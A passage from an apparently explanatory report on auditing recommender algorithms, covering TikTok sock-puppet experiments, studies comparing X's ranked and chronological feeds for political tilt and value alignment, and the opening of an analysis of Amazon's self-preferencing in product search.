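The audits so far used fixed scripts, such as watching each video for a minute. *AutoLike* proposes replacing these scripts with reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program tries actions and learns from a score called the reward. The auditor chooses a target, and the program has to learn which actions move the feed towards it. It can skip, watch, like, bookmark or repost each video.

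Two language-processing models, one to transcribe the sound and one to classify the text, rate each video from 0 to 1 for how well it matches a topic and for how negative it is. If the target is sad videos about mental health, the ideal rating is 1 on both scales. The reward depends on how close the next video comes:

reward = 1 − (distance from the target ÷ √2)

Dividing by √2, the greatest possible distance, keeps the reward between 0 and 1. A cheerful cat video rated 0.1 on both scales earns 0.1. One rated 0.6 for topic and 0.8 for negativity earns about 0.68. After each action, the program updates its estimate of what that action is worth in that situation:

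new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate for the next situation − old estimate)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and γ sets how much weight it gives to later rewards. γ matters because an action may not lead to a reward right away. For example, bookmarking a video about dieting might bring videos about eating disorders only some time later.

The learning program would have needed thousands of videos for each target, and TikTok's bot detection made that impractical. In the eight live experiments, including the control, the accounts instead liked a video if the classifier was confident enough that it fit the target, and skipped it otherwise. The experiments therefore show that likes can steer the feed, but not that a program can learn the best way to steer it.

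An account that liked pet videos got about three times as many of them as a control account that only scrolled. One that liked sad videos about mental health got twice as many as the control at first and three times as many by the end. But an account that liked sad videos on any subject saw no more of them than the control did. The researchers suspect that TikTok personalises more by topic than by mood. The evidence for such a norm is limited, because each experiment used only one account, and even identical accounts can receive quite different feeds.

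A program that worked as planned would measure how easily a determined user could reach a kind of video, which is close to what Akpinar and colleagues call reachability. Researchers could use it to check whether harmful material can be reached. They would learn little about what TikTok shows people who aren't looking for that material, because the program searches for whatever behaviour brings up the most of it. Classifier mistakes would also affect the results. The classifier in these experiments often labelled videos about eating disorders as mental health, so a program could get high rewards for finding videos on the wrong subject.

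The method could still improve on the partisan audit. Researchers could run one copy of the program to find Republican videos and another to find Democratic ones, then compare how many actions each needed. A difference would be harder to attribute to a script that happened to suit one party, though it could still come from differences in the supply of videos.

### After the change of ownership

On 22 January 2026, TikTok's American business moved to a new joint venture. According to Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga*, ByteDance kept almost 20 per cent, and the technology company Oracle and two investment firms took 15 per cent each. Oracle can audit the algorithm but can't change it alone or block updates based on technology that ByteDance still owns.

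Within days, users complained that the app was limiting posts about Jeffrey Epstein and about people shot dead by federal agents in Minneapolis (Bennett, Schmitz and Sagalyn, *TikTok users say they are being censored after change to U.S. ownership*). TikTok denied that anything had changed and blamed a server outage.

Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* reports how eight political and social scientists counted public posts containing certain words. On 25 January, posts about the shootings fell to almost zero, then recovered within about a day. Posts containing "recipe" and "oscar" fell at the same time, which fits an outage much better than political censorship. The researchers couldn't rule out smaller-scale suppression.

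Some users also said that political videos had become rarer in the For You feed. The researchers couldn't test this directly because they had data on posts and total views, not on individual feeds. Sock puppets could provide that evidence, but nobody appears to have published a repeat of the partisan audit under the new owners. A repeat would be hard to interpret because Ibrahim and colleagues' last data are from 14 months before the takeover, and a different result could reflect an update ByteDance made in between.

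## Twitter and X: the ranked feed compared with the chronological feed

Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in October 2022 and renamed X the following July, lets users switch from the ranked feed to one that lists the newest posts from the accounts they follow. Researchers can therefore collect both feeds for the same person at the same moment, a comparison the TikTok audits lacked, and attribute the difference to the recommender.

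### Choosing a baseline

Amplification compares exposure in the ranked feed with exposure in a baseline:

amplification = (exposure in the ranked feed ÷ exposure in the baseline) − 1

If a user follows a news agency that posts 90 times a day and ten friends who each post once a day, the agency will on average have written nine of the ten newest posts. If it wrote three of the top ten posts in the ranked feed, its amplification is 3 ÷ 9 − 1, or −67 per cent, and an auditor would report that the recommender demotes news.

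If the auditor's baseline instead gives each of the 11 accounts an equal share of the ten places, the agency's share is 0.91 of a place. Its three posts in the same ranked feed then amount to an amplification of about +230 per cent.

An auditor who uses the chronological feed as a baseline adopts its norms: newer posts come first, accounts that post more take up more of the feed, and nobody sees a stranger's post unless someone they follow shares it. This baseline has the advantage that it is a real feed people can choose. But a difference between the two feeds may reflect the chronological feed's norms as much as the recommender's.

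### Ten posts from each feed

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the two feeds post by post. PNAS Nexus published the final version in 2025, but the data come from 11 to 27 February 2023, about four months after Musk took over Twitter.

The researchers recruited 806 American users, who could take part up to four times and completed 1,730 sessions. In each session, a browser extension recorded the first ten posts in the user's ranked feed while an overlay hid them. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest posts from the accounts the user followed. On average, the two lists had 2.35 posts in common.

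Users then rated all the posts from both feeds, mixed together in random order. They said how angry, anxious, happy and sad each author seemed, and how the post made them feel. If they thought a post was political, they also said which way it leaned, whether it expressed hostility towards the opposing side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about the left or the right. Finally, they said whether they wanted Twitter to show them posts like each one.

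Users saw some anger in 26 per cent of the ranked posts and 18 per cent of the chronological ones. Posts hostile to the opposing side made up 11.6 per cent of the ranked feed and 8.5 per cent of the chronological feed. Milli and colleagues report effect sizes of 0.47 standard deviations for the intensity of anger and 0.24 for hostility. The standard deviation here measures how much chronological feeds vary between users, so these differences are moderate.

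The two feeds had about the same number of political posts, but 62 per cent of those in the ranked feed expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent in the chronological feed. Posts from the ranked feed also made users feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations. That was a reaction to individual posts and may not have lasted.

The researchers had expected the ranked feed to make people happier and less angry, because platforms keep the versions of a ranking that bring users back. It made people slightly happier, but it also made them angrier, sadder and more anxious.

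Readers' politics can affect which posts they judge hostile, so the researchers also had the language model GPT-4 label the posts from their text alone. The results were similar. The sample was young, and 77 per cent of it leaned left.

The accounts in the two feeds differed sharply. The news agency Reuters wrote 532 of the chronological posts and only 14 of the ranked ones, much like the invented agency above. Musk wrote 151 of the chronological posts and 1,387 of the ranked ones, or about one in 12 ranked posts. No other account gained more than 144 posts. During the study, the newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter had added code to boost Musk's posts, which Musk denied.

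### What users said they wanted

The ranked feed was only slightly better than the chronological feed at showing users posts they wanted more of (65 per cent against 63 per cent). It did worse with political posts, 22 per cent of which users didn't want, compared with 16 per cent in the chronological feed. Yet Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. Its ranking evidently gave more weight to engagement than to stated preferences, at least for politics.

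The survey shows that the posts people say they want differ from the posts they engage with, so a company that ranks by engagement has chosen between the two. The survey can't establish which is the truer preference. People may give answers that flatter themselves, and someone who keeps reading angry posts may in fact want them.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on users' ratings. They scored the roughly 20 posts that each user had rated, giving 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. In a variant, they broke ties in favour of posts without hostility to the opposing side.

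| Average per post | Chronological | Twitter's ranking | Stated preference | Stated preference, hostility breaks ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile to the opposing side | 8.5% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Author's anger (0 to 4) | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Reader's happiness (0 to 4) | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.25 | 1.28 |
| Effect on view of opponents (−2 to 2) | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| User wants such posts (−1 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

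Reranking by stated preference removed most of the extra anger and hostility, almost entirely by dropping posts from the user's political opponents, including their attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the opponents stayed about as common as before, so a feed built this way could be more pleasant but also more one-sided. Users' views of their opponents were not significantly better than with Twitter's ranking.

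The variant avoided most of this drawback. Many users said yes to more than ten posts, so the researchers could leave out hostile ones without replacing them with posts people wanted less. But the tie-break treats hostility between political camps as bad even when readers enjoy it, which is a norm the users did not choose.

The gains in the last row of the table are partly circular, because the researchers ranked the posts by the same answers they then averaged. A real platform would have to predict those answers for posts that nobody had rated, and it would have thousands to choose from. Users might welcome civil posts from their opponents, but there may have been few of these in a pool of 20, about half of which Twitter had picked for engagement.

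### The experiment inside Twitter

Milli and colleagues could see what was at the top of 806 people's feeds, but not how many people a politician reached across the whole platform. Twitter could measure that reach. When it introduced machine-learned ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1 per cent of all users on the chronological feed. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021) compared this group with a random 4 per cent who had the ranked feed. The researchers worked for Twitter, apart from one paid consultant. Their data run from April to August 2020, more than two years before Musk bought the company.

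The study counted someone as reached if at least half of a post was visible on that person's screen for half a second. If 3 per cent of the ranked group and 2 per cent of the chronological group saw a party's posts on a given day, the party's amplification would be 50 per cent. No outsider could have run this study, because only the company can withhold ranking from a random group for years and log what everyone sees.

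The study covered 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries. In six of them, the ranked feed amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The gap was widest in Canada, where the feed amplified the Conservatives by 167 per cent and the Liberals by 43 per cent. In Britain, the figures were 176 per cent for the Conservatives and 112 per cent for Labour. The difference was statistically significant in every country except Germany. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones.

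But when Huszár and colleagues calculated amplification for each politician separately, they found no significant link with party. The two results are compatible because politicians' audiences can overlap. In an invented example, two politicians from one party each reach 100 people in the chronological group, with no overlap, and 200 people in a ranked group of the same size, so each has an amplification of 100 per cent. If their audiences remain separate, the party's reach also doubles, from 200 to 400. If the ranked feed shows both politicians to the same 200 people, the party's reach stays at 200 and its amplification is zero. The right's advantage may therefore mean that the ranked feed spread right-wing politicians across more people, rather than favouring each of them.

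The results for American news depended on who rated the outlets' politics. With one set of ratings, strongly partisan outlets gained more than centrist ones, and those on the right gained slightly more than those on the left. With the other, strongly left-wing outlets gained noticeably less than the rest.

The groups also weren't fully separate. People with the chronological feed still saw posts that users of the ranked feed had shared, so Huszár and colleagues think they underestimated the effect. Another concern is that Twitter could have blocked the paper. Several departments, including public policy and investor relations, had to approve it, though the researchers say that none of them asked for changes.

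### Posts from strangers

About half of the posts in X's ranked feed now come from accounts that the user doesn't follow. These posts have no chronological counterpart, because a list of the newest posts from every stranger on X would be useless. In *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) instead built a baseline from sock puppet accounts. They ran 120 accounts from 2 October to 19 November 2024, around the presidential election, and collected 9.79 million posts. Thirty accounts followed left-leaning media and Democrats, 30 followed right-leaning media and Republicans, 30 followed a balanced mix, and 30 followed nobody. None of the accounts liked, clicked or replied to anything.

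The researchers counted how often each author appeared per 1,000 posts, giving more weight to posts near the top. They then compared the partisan accounts with the balanced ones:

amplification = (exposure in partisan feeds + 1) ÷ (exposure in balanced feeds + 1) − 1

An author who scores 5 in the left-leaning accounts' feeds and 3 in the balanced ones has an amplification of (5 + 1) ÷ (3 + 1) − 1, or 50 per cent. Adding 1 to each score prevents an author who hardly appears in the balanced feeds from getting an enormous figure. Left-leaning accounts saw more of left-leaning authors and less of right-leaning ones, and the reverse was true for right-leaning accounts.

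This seems to contradict Milli and colleagues, who found that the ranked feed doubled left-leaning users' exposure to the right, from 8 to 16 per cent of the political posts they saw. The different baselines explain at least part of the difference. Milli and colleagues compared the ranked feed with posts from the accounts a user had chosen to follow, while Ye and colleagues compared it with the feed of someone who follows both parties. A left-leaning user's ranked feed can show more conservatives than the accounts they follow would, but fewer than the feed of someone who follows both parties.

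Accounts that followed nobody were shown more from the right than from the left. Among the 20 authors they saw most, those on the right received 30 per cent of the exposure and those on the left 13 per cent. Among the top 100, the figures were 31 and 21 per cent. Ye and colleagues describe this as a default right-leaning bias, but they don't report how much each side posted or how popular its posts were. If right-leaning posts were more plentiful or more popular on X that autumn, a recommender that ignored politics could give the same result. The last two weeks of data also came after Donald Trump's victory, which probably increased attention to the right.

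### Seven weeks with one feed

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on X, run without the company's help. The researchers paid American users to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed, using the switch that X gives all users. The experiment lasted about seven weeks between July and September 2023, and 4,965 people completed it. Some also installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts of both feeds.

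The researchers had a language model classify these posts, about 268,000 from each feed:

| Share of all posts | Chronological | Ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

After adjusting for differences between users, the researchers found that conservative posts were 20 per cent more common in the ranked feed than in the chronological feed, and liberal posts 3 per cent more common. X therefore amplified conservatives relative to the chronological baseline. The ranked feed still leaned heavily liberal compared with an even split, with nearly two liberal posts for every conservative one, partly because 46 per cent of the participants were Democrats and only 21 per cent were Republicans.

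In the same experiment, people who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked feed ended up more conservative on several questions than those who stayed on the chronological feed. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that matter to Republicans, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable. They were also 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Their party allegiance and their feelings about the two parties didn't change.

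Switching the other way, from the ranked feed to the chronological one, had no significant effect on political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the ranked feed had changed whom people followed. Users who switched to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists, and would have kept seeing their posts after switching back. Users who had always preferred the chronological feed may also differ from others in ways the survey didn't measure, which could explain some of the difference between the two results.

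The change in whom people follow is a problem for every study that uses the chronological feed as a baseline. By the end of the study, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the ranked feed contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who hadn't, although few participants supplied these data. A follow list is therefore partly a product of earlier recommendations. If the recommender has favoured one side for years, the baseline already includes some of that effect, and studies that use it underestimate the amplification.

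The changes in opinion are only indirect evidence of X's norms, because they also depend on who is reading. Among Democrats, the conservative share of political posts was 9.3 per cent in the ranked feed and 5.4 per cent in the chronological one, yet their opinions hardly moved. Among Republicans and independents, the shares were much closer, at 54.2 and 52.4 per cent, yet the shift in opinion came mainly from them. A researcher who inferred the norm from the attitudes would wrongly conclude that X had changed the feeds of Republicans and independents more than those of Democrats. A politically even-handed feed could also move opinion to the right if conservative activists were more persuasive.

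### A political preference or a by-product

All four datasets show some tilt to the right. Even in Milli and colleagues' mostly left-leaning sample, right-leaning posts made up 23 per cent of political posts in the ranked feed and 16 per cent in the chronological one, while the left-leaning share was 43 per cent in both. The company or its owner may have wanted the tilt, or it may be a by-product of ranking by engagement.

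Musk's politics can't explain the tilt in 2020, when he didn't own the company. The other three datasets come from his time as owner, but only the 2024 sock-puppet study ran after he endorsed Trump in July of that year. These studies can't show whether the tilt grew under him, because each used a different baseline or sample. They measured the reach of legislators, the top ten posts shown to paid volunteers, the first 100 posts shown to a survey panel, and the feeds of empty accounts.

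A possible mechanism for the by-product came from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, in *Twitter Amplifies Conservative Politicians. Is it Because Users Mock Them?* (2021). Twitter users often reply to or quote a post to ridicule it, while a plain retweet usually means approval. The researchers scored posts by members of Congress like this:

ratio = (replies and quotes − retweets) ÷ (replies and quotes + retweets)

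A post with 300 replies and quotes and 100 retweets scores (300 − 100) ÷ 400, or 0.5. The two members with the highest typical scores in 2021 were Democratic senators who had obstructed their own party, and the next 18 were all Republicans. A recommender that counts mocking replies as engagement would show such posts to more people. According to Twitter's 2023 documentation, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. This makes the effect plausible, though the researchers say they haven't shown that it happened.

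If mockery lifted conservatives' posts, individual conservative politicians should tend to gain more than individual liberal ones, but Huszár and colleagues found no such pattern. Their result fits poorly with this theory, and equally poorly with the theory that Twitter boosted conservative politicians directly. However, amplification varied so much within each party that the researchers could have missed a modest difference.

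Milli and colleagues' data fit the by-product explanation better. Posts that left-leaning users called "far right" rose from 2 per cent of the political posts they saw in the chronological feed to 6 per cent in the ranked one. Posts that right-leaning users called "far left" rose from 4 to 8 per cent. A boost for the right would not produce the second change, but a recommender that had learned what provokes people would produce both. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) also traces the mismatch between X's feed and users' values to engagement.

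The treatment of news outlets may also matter. In Gauthier and colleagues' data, liberal and conservative news both lost more than half their share in the ranked feed. Because liberal news had a larger share in the chronological feed, it fell by 4.8 percentage points, while conservative news fell by 1.8. That 3-point gap is larger than the 1.9-point difference between the gains of conservative and liberal posts, so a rule that disadvantaged all news outlets equally could have tilted the feed to the right. Part of the outlets' loss comes from the chronological baseline, which gives them a large share because they post so often.

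The best evidence of a deliberate preference is the gain to Musk's own account in February 2023, which was more than eight times the next largest and is hard to explain by popularity alone. None of these four studies demonstrates a boost for his party, which would be a different norm from boosting the platform's owner.

In its statement on the 2021 study, Twitter said that "all algorithms amplify" and that amplification is a problem only if the preferential treatment comes from how the algorithm is built rather than how people interact with it. That distinction is less clear than it sounds, because the effect of people's angry replies on the ranking depends on how much weight Twitter gives to replies. If a company measures a political skew and keeps the weights that produce it, it has accepted the skew, even if nobody wanted it at first.

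To tell the two readings apart, researchers would need pairs of left-wing and right-wing posts for which the system predicted equal engagement from the same user. If the right-wing posts still ranked higher, predicted engagement could not be the reason. X's published code includes some of the multipliers that might cause such a gap, but the company does not publish its predictions for each user.

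## X: comparing the values in the feed with the values users hold

Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users whether they wanted more posts like the ones they had just read. The answers show how users judged each post but not what they care about more generally. Epstein and colleagues began with people's values in life and tested whether X's ranked feed promotes posts that express those values.

### Nineteen values in a circle

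The psychologist Shalom Schwartz defines values as goals that guide people's lives across many situations and that matter more to some people than to others. The first version of his theory, from 1992, had ten values and rested on questionnaires from 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries. The refined version has 19, in four groups:

| Group | Values | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Caring, dependability, universal concern, preservation of nature, tolerance | Self-enhancement |
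| Conservation | Personal security, societal security, tradition, rule conformity, interpersonal conformity, humility | Openness to change |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, dominance, resources, face | Self-transcendence |
| Openness to change | Self-directed thoughts, self-directed actions, stimulation, hedonism | Conservation |

"Conservation" here means keeping society and its customs stable, "resources" means wealth, and "face" means protecting one's public image.

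Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as tradition and rule conformity, come from similar motives. Values on opposite sides tend to conflict, so someone who puts achievement first will sometimes have to neglect caring.

### Labelling the values in a post

Researchers use language models to find these values in large numbers of posts. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the text, images and links of each post, definitions of all 19 values and two examples they had scored themselves. The model returned a score from 0 to 6 for each value, with 6 meaning the post strongly reflects it.

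People often disagree about these scores. For *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) had 1,079 Americans rate 30 posts each, from a pool of 5,211 that had appeared in real X feeds. The researchers measured agreement between raters of the same post by rank correlation, which is 1 if two raters put the 19 values in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

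| One person's ratings compared with | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Another person's | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters' | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o's, without further training | 0.165 |
| GPT-4o's, after training on posts that people agreed about | 0.294 |
| The trained model's, adjusted to that person | 0.334 |

The raters had completed a short training, so misunderstood definitions probably don't explain most of the disagreement. One post described an American football player who publicly thanked his primary school teacher. One rater emphasised his gratitude to someone who had inspired him, while another wrote that the post was "about his success". Both readings are reasonable. For eight of the 19 values, how strongly raters held the value predicted whether they saw it in a post.

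The method in the last row of the table accounts for such differences. Each person first answers 25 questions about posts that had divided earlier raters, and a statistical model uses the answers to predict how that person would read other posts. Epstein and colleagues used this method in their study of X.

The correlations somewhat understate agreement because most posts express few values, so most scores are zero. If one rater sees only caring in a post and another sees only dependability, the correlation is about −0.05, even though they agree that the other 17 values are absent.

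The average error can make the model look better than it is. The trained model's scores differed from the raters' consensus by 0.76 points on average, compared with 1.11 for an individual rater. But raters gave the posts less than half a point for dominance on average, so a model that always answered zero for dominance would be off by about that much, which is less than the trained model's error of 0.57.

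An experiment by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues gives better evidence that users can recognise the labelled values in a feed. They collected about 270 posts from each participant's ranked feed and sorted them by GPT-4o's scores for one value that the participant held strongly. They then showed the participant the top 20 posts from the sorted feed beside the top 20 in X's order and asked which set contained more of that value. Participants chose correctly in 76 per cent of trials, against 50 per cent expected from guessing. They were always right about preservation of nature but did no better than chance on interpersonal conformity. The comparison was fairly easy because the sorted feed contained the posts with the highest scores.

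Neither scale can record that a post mentions a value in order to attack it, so a feed that promotes attacks on caring can look like one that leaves caring out. Under Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' instructions, a post that ridicules tradition gets a 0 for tradition, the same score as a post that has nothing to do with tradition. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh, 2026), a study of debates on Reddit, uses a scheme that separates values a comment opposes from values it doesn't mention.

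### What X promoted in autumn 2024

Epstein and colleagues recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. The participants reported their own values and installed a browser extension that collected their For You feed, which X ranks, and their Following feed. The researchers used posts from followed accounts as the baseline, much as in the earlier comparisons with the chronological feed. They estimated whether X was more or less likely to promote posts from this pool into the For You feed when the posts expressed a given value.

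Conservation values gained most, with a coefficient of 0.133, led by rule conformity, societal security and tradition. Openness to change, which includes enjoyment and novelty, gained a little (0.034), although Jahanbakhsh and colleagues had suggested that ranking by engagement favours those two values. Self-enhancement (−0.036) and self-transcendence (−0.054) lost prominence, and X demoted posts about caring, dependability, universal concern and nature.

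The researchers then compared the values in the feeds with each user's own. The values in posts from followed accounts matched fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.302 and no difference between the parties. The values that X amplified did not match, with an average correlation of −0.150 overall, −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans.

An invented example with five values shows how strong such a correlation is. A user ranks them in this order: caring, tolerance, achievement, tradition, rule conformity. X promotes tradition most, followed by caring, rule conformity, achievement and tolerance. If d is the difference between a value's two ranks and n is the number of values, then

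rank correlation = 1 − (6 × sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

The differences are 1 for caring, 3 for tolerance, 1 for achievement, 3 for tradition and 2 for rule conformity. Their squares add up to 24, so the correlation is 1 − 144 ÷ 120, or −0.2. X promotes this user's favourite value second most, yet the correlation is close to the Democrats' figure, so the mismatch for Democrats exists but is fairly weak.

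For Republicans there may be no mismatch. When Epstein and colleagues repeated the study, the correlation was −0.199 for Democrats and +0.037 for Republicans. In a general-audience article republished by the technology site Stuff, three of the researchers write that the amplified content is more than four times as misaligned for Democrats as for Republicans. That ratio is not very informative, because the Republican figure is so close to zero that its sign changed in the repeat study.

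All these figures depend on the researchers' chosen norm that a feed should reflect its user's values. But people may value something without wanting to read about it. Someone who cares deeply about personal security, for example, may not enjoy a feed full of posts about burglaries. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues partly tested the norm by letting people rearrange their own feeds with a slider for each value. Participants often chose settings that matched their personal values, and the resulting order had almost nothing in common with X's. So the norm seems reasonable for many users, though not for everyone.

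### Two limits of the comparison

The different correlations for Democrats and Republicans may not mean that X treats the two groups differently. The article describes comparing each person's values with "the amplification coefficient for each value", and refers to the same coefficients that give the overall pattern. If one set of coefficients applies to everybody, the correlation measures how well a person's values fit what X promotes on average. For example, if X ranked posts in exactly the same way for two users, promoting tradition and demoting caring, the user who put caring first would have a negative correlation and the user who put tradition first would have a positive one. The gap between the parties could then come entirely from differences in what Democrats and Republicans value.

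The measure also covers only posts from accounts that the user follows. The For You feed includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and X might choose those to fit the user's values better or worse. The figures therefore describe how X selects posts from a user's own network, not how it selects posts for the whole feed.

### Containing, promoting and holding a value

People often confuse three claims when they discuss results like these. A feed contains a value such as tradition if many of its posts express it, perhaps because the user follows several churches. X promotes tradition if posts that express it are more likely to reach the ranked feed than other posts from the same accounts. X holds tradition as a value if the people who run the company want users to see more of it.

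Epstein and colleagues have evidence for the first two claims. The correlation of 0.302 concerns what the followed accounts' posts contain, and the coefficients concern promotion. But a coefficient can't show that the ranking responds to tradition itself rather than to something that often accompanies it. The researchers collected their data in the weeks before a presidential election in which crime and immigration were prominent subjects. If the language model labels most crime stories as societal security, a recommender that promotes crime stories because people argue about them will seem to promote societal security.

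Attacks on a value cause a similar difficulty. The negative coefficient for caring could mean that X demotes posts about looking after people, or that it promotes posts that sneer at people, since these may also score 0 for caring. Users would experience these two norms very differently. Random disagreement between raters matters less, because it tends to push the coefficients towards zero rather than create a pattern. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein and colleagues also found that raters disagreed with the consensus about as much over For You posts as over Following posts.

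The study provides no evidence that X holds these values, and the pattern would be odd for a person who did. In Schwartz's theory, a person who cares a lot about conservation tends to care less about its opposite, openness to change. X amplified both, and it demoted both self-enhancement and its opposite, self-transcendence. This looks more like a by-product of ranking posts by something other than values than like one person's priorities.

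### Why replies might cause the mismatch

Epstein and colleagues suggest that X misinterprets replies. For 24 hours after collecting the feeds, the extension recorded which posts participants liked, reposted and replied to. The researchers then estimated which values were associated with each kind of engagement and compared these with the participants' own values. They also asked participants which values they thought the feed amplified.

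| Average correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values that X amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values that users thought X amplified | 0.031 | 0.162 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

Likes and reposts went mostly to posts that fitted people's values. Replies didn't follow this pattern, and Democrats' replies leaned slightly towards posts that clashed with their values. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of the recorded engagement, but at the reply weight in Twitter's 2023 documentation, seven replies would count for more than 93 likes.

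The proposed mechanism is a feedback loop. A Democrat sees a post that offends her and replies with an objection. X's model learns to predict that she will reply to similar posts and moves them up her feed. She then replies to some of those as well.

The researchers measured which values the posts expressed, which posts X promoted and which posts people engaged with. They inferred that X had learned what to promote from users' replies. The evidence for that inference is thin, because it comes from 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, of which only about 65 were replies. These replies also came after the feeds they are meant to explain, so they can only indicate what users had probably been doing before. And if the coefficients are the same for everybody, the study hasn't shown that people who argue more get feeds that clash more with their values, as the inference predicts. A direct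 test would be to pay a random half of a group of users to stop replying for several weeks and then compare the two halves' feeds. Epstein and colleagues say that others still need to test the mechanism causally.

Articles for the public state the findings more confidently. In the article that Stuff republished, the researchers call the extra weight on replies "the smoking gun". *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that users were more likely to engage with content they disagreed with. The study's results suggest the opposite for likes and reposts, which made up 93 per cent of the engagement.

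In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Ziv Epstein, the study's first author, said the partisan gap might exist because X has more right-wing content overall or because Democrats engage more often with posts they disagree with. He didn't want to speculate further.

*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) supports the idea of a general tilt. Compared with the Following feed, X's ranked feed showed left-leaning users at least 22 per cent more right-leaning content and right-leaning users 17 per cent less left-leaning content. The researchers interpret this as a "level effect", in which X gives right-leaning posts a larger share of everyone's feed. If so, Democrats would see more posts that clash with their values even if they never replied to anything.

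But the same audit found that X amplified toxic content by 80 per cent for left-leaning users and had no significant effect on it for right-leaning ones. That gap is easier to explain if X responds to left-leaning users' angry reactions by showing them more provocative posts. It could also arise without this feedback loop, if the right-leaning posts that X added to left-leaning users' feeds were more toxic than posts from the accounts they followed.

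Popularity is another possible cause. In Epstein and colleagues' data, the values associated with high engagement across the platform were closer to Republicans' values than to Democrats'. A recommender that favoured popular posts would therefore tend to suit Republicans better. The AI-agent audit is some evidence against this explanation for the Democrats' mismatch, because X's amplification of posts with a large reach was concentrated among right-leaning users.

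### X's response

X did not answer 404 Media's request for comment. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, replied in a post on X that the ranking had once favoured replies but that "this is no longer true". He wrote that the model's prediction of replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait" (posts designed to provoke anger), and that X had known angry replies were bringing people more of it. According to Bier, X changed the ranking the month before, apparently in July 2026, by multiplying the reply prediction by 15 for posts from friends. He said this had cut ragebait roughly tenfold.

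Bier's admission is stronger evidence for the reply loop than the 65 replies are, because X's staff could see the predictions and test changes to them. But he didn't say that the loop affected Democrats more, and ragebait isn't the same as a clash of values. X knew about the effect for some time before acting against it, so it may have tolerated ragebait for engagement, but it evidently didn't want as much as it was getting.

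The change might not have improved the figures in Epstein and colleagues' study. If a "friend" is any account the user follows, the boost helps those accounts compete with strangers, which could well reduce ragebait in the whole feed. But among followed accounts, it makes a predicted reply count 15 times as much as before relative to a like. The study measured amplification only among those accounts, so the mismatch it found could have grown. If "friend" means only people who follow each other, the boost would favour conversations between acquaintances over arguments with politicians and pundits, and the mismatch would probably shrink. We can't tell which happened from Epstein and colleagues' main data, because they come from almost two years before the change.

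## Amazon: reconstructing a product ranking from its results

The studies of X estimated how one property of a post, such as its politics or the values it expressed, affected how likely it was to be promoted. Researchers can also try to rebuild a whole ranking. They collect many rankings, record the visible features of each item and fit a simpler model that predicts which items rank highest. Then they remove features to see which ones the predictions depend on. Researchers call the simpler model a surrogate because it stands in for a system they can't inspect.

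Amazon's product search suits this method. Like a recommender, it must determine which items deserve the top places, though it starts from a shopper's query. Nearly every product has a price, a star rating and a number of reviews. Amazon also has an obvious reason to skew the ranking, because it sells its own brands alongside competitors' brands. Economists and regulators call it self-preferencing when a platform ranks its own goods above comparable ones from other companies.

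### The Markup's investigation of 2021

The best-known attempt to reconstruct Amazon's product ranking is by The Markup, an American news site that investigates technology, which explains its method in *How We Analyzed Amazon’s Treatment of Its “Brands” in Search Results* (2021). The reporters gathered 11,342 popular queries from the suggestions in shopping sites' search bars and from Amazon's lists of top searches. On 21 January 2021, they ran all of them in an automated browser without logging in. They kept the 3,492 searches that had at least one Amazon brand on the first page. These brands include ones that other companies make but sell only on Amazon, which Amazon also calls "our brands". Amazon had no public list of these products, so the reporters compiled one with 137,428 entries.

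| | Share of all products shown | Share of first places |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon brands | 5.8% | 19.5% |
| Competing brands | 76.9% | 20.8% |
| Advertisements marked "sponsored" | 17.3% | 59.7% |

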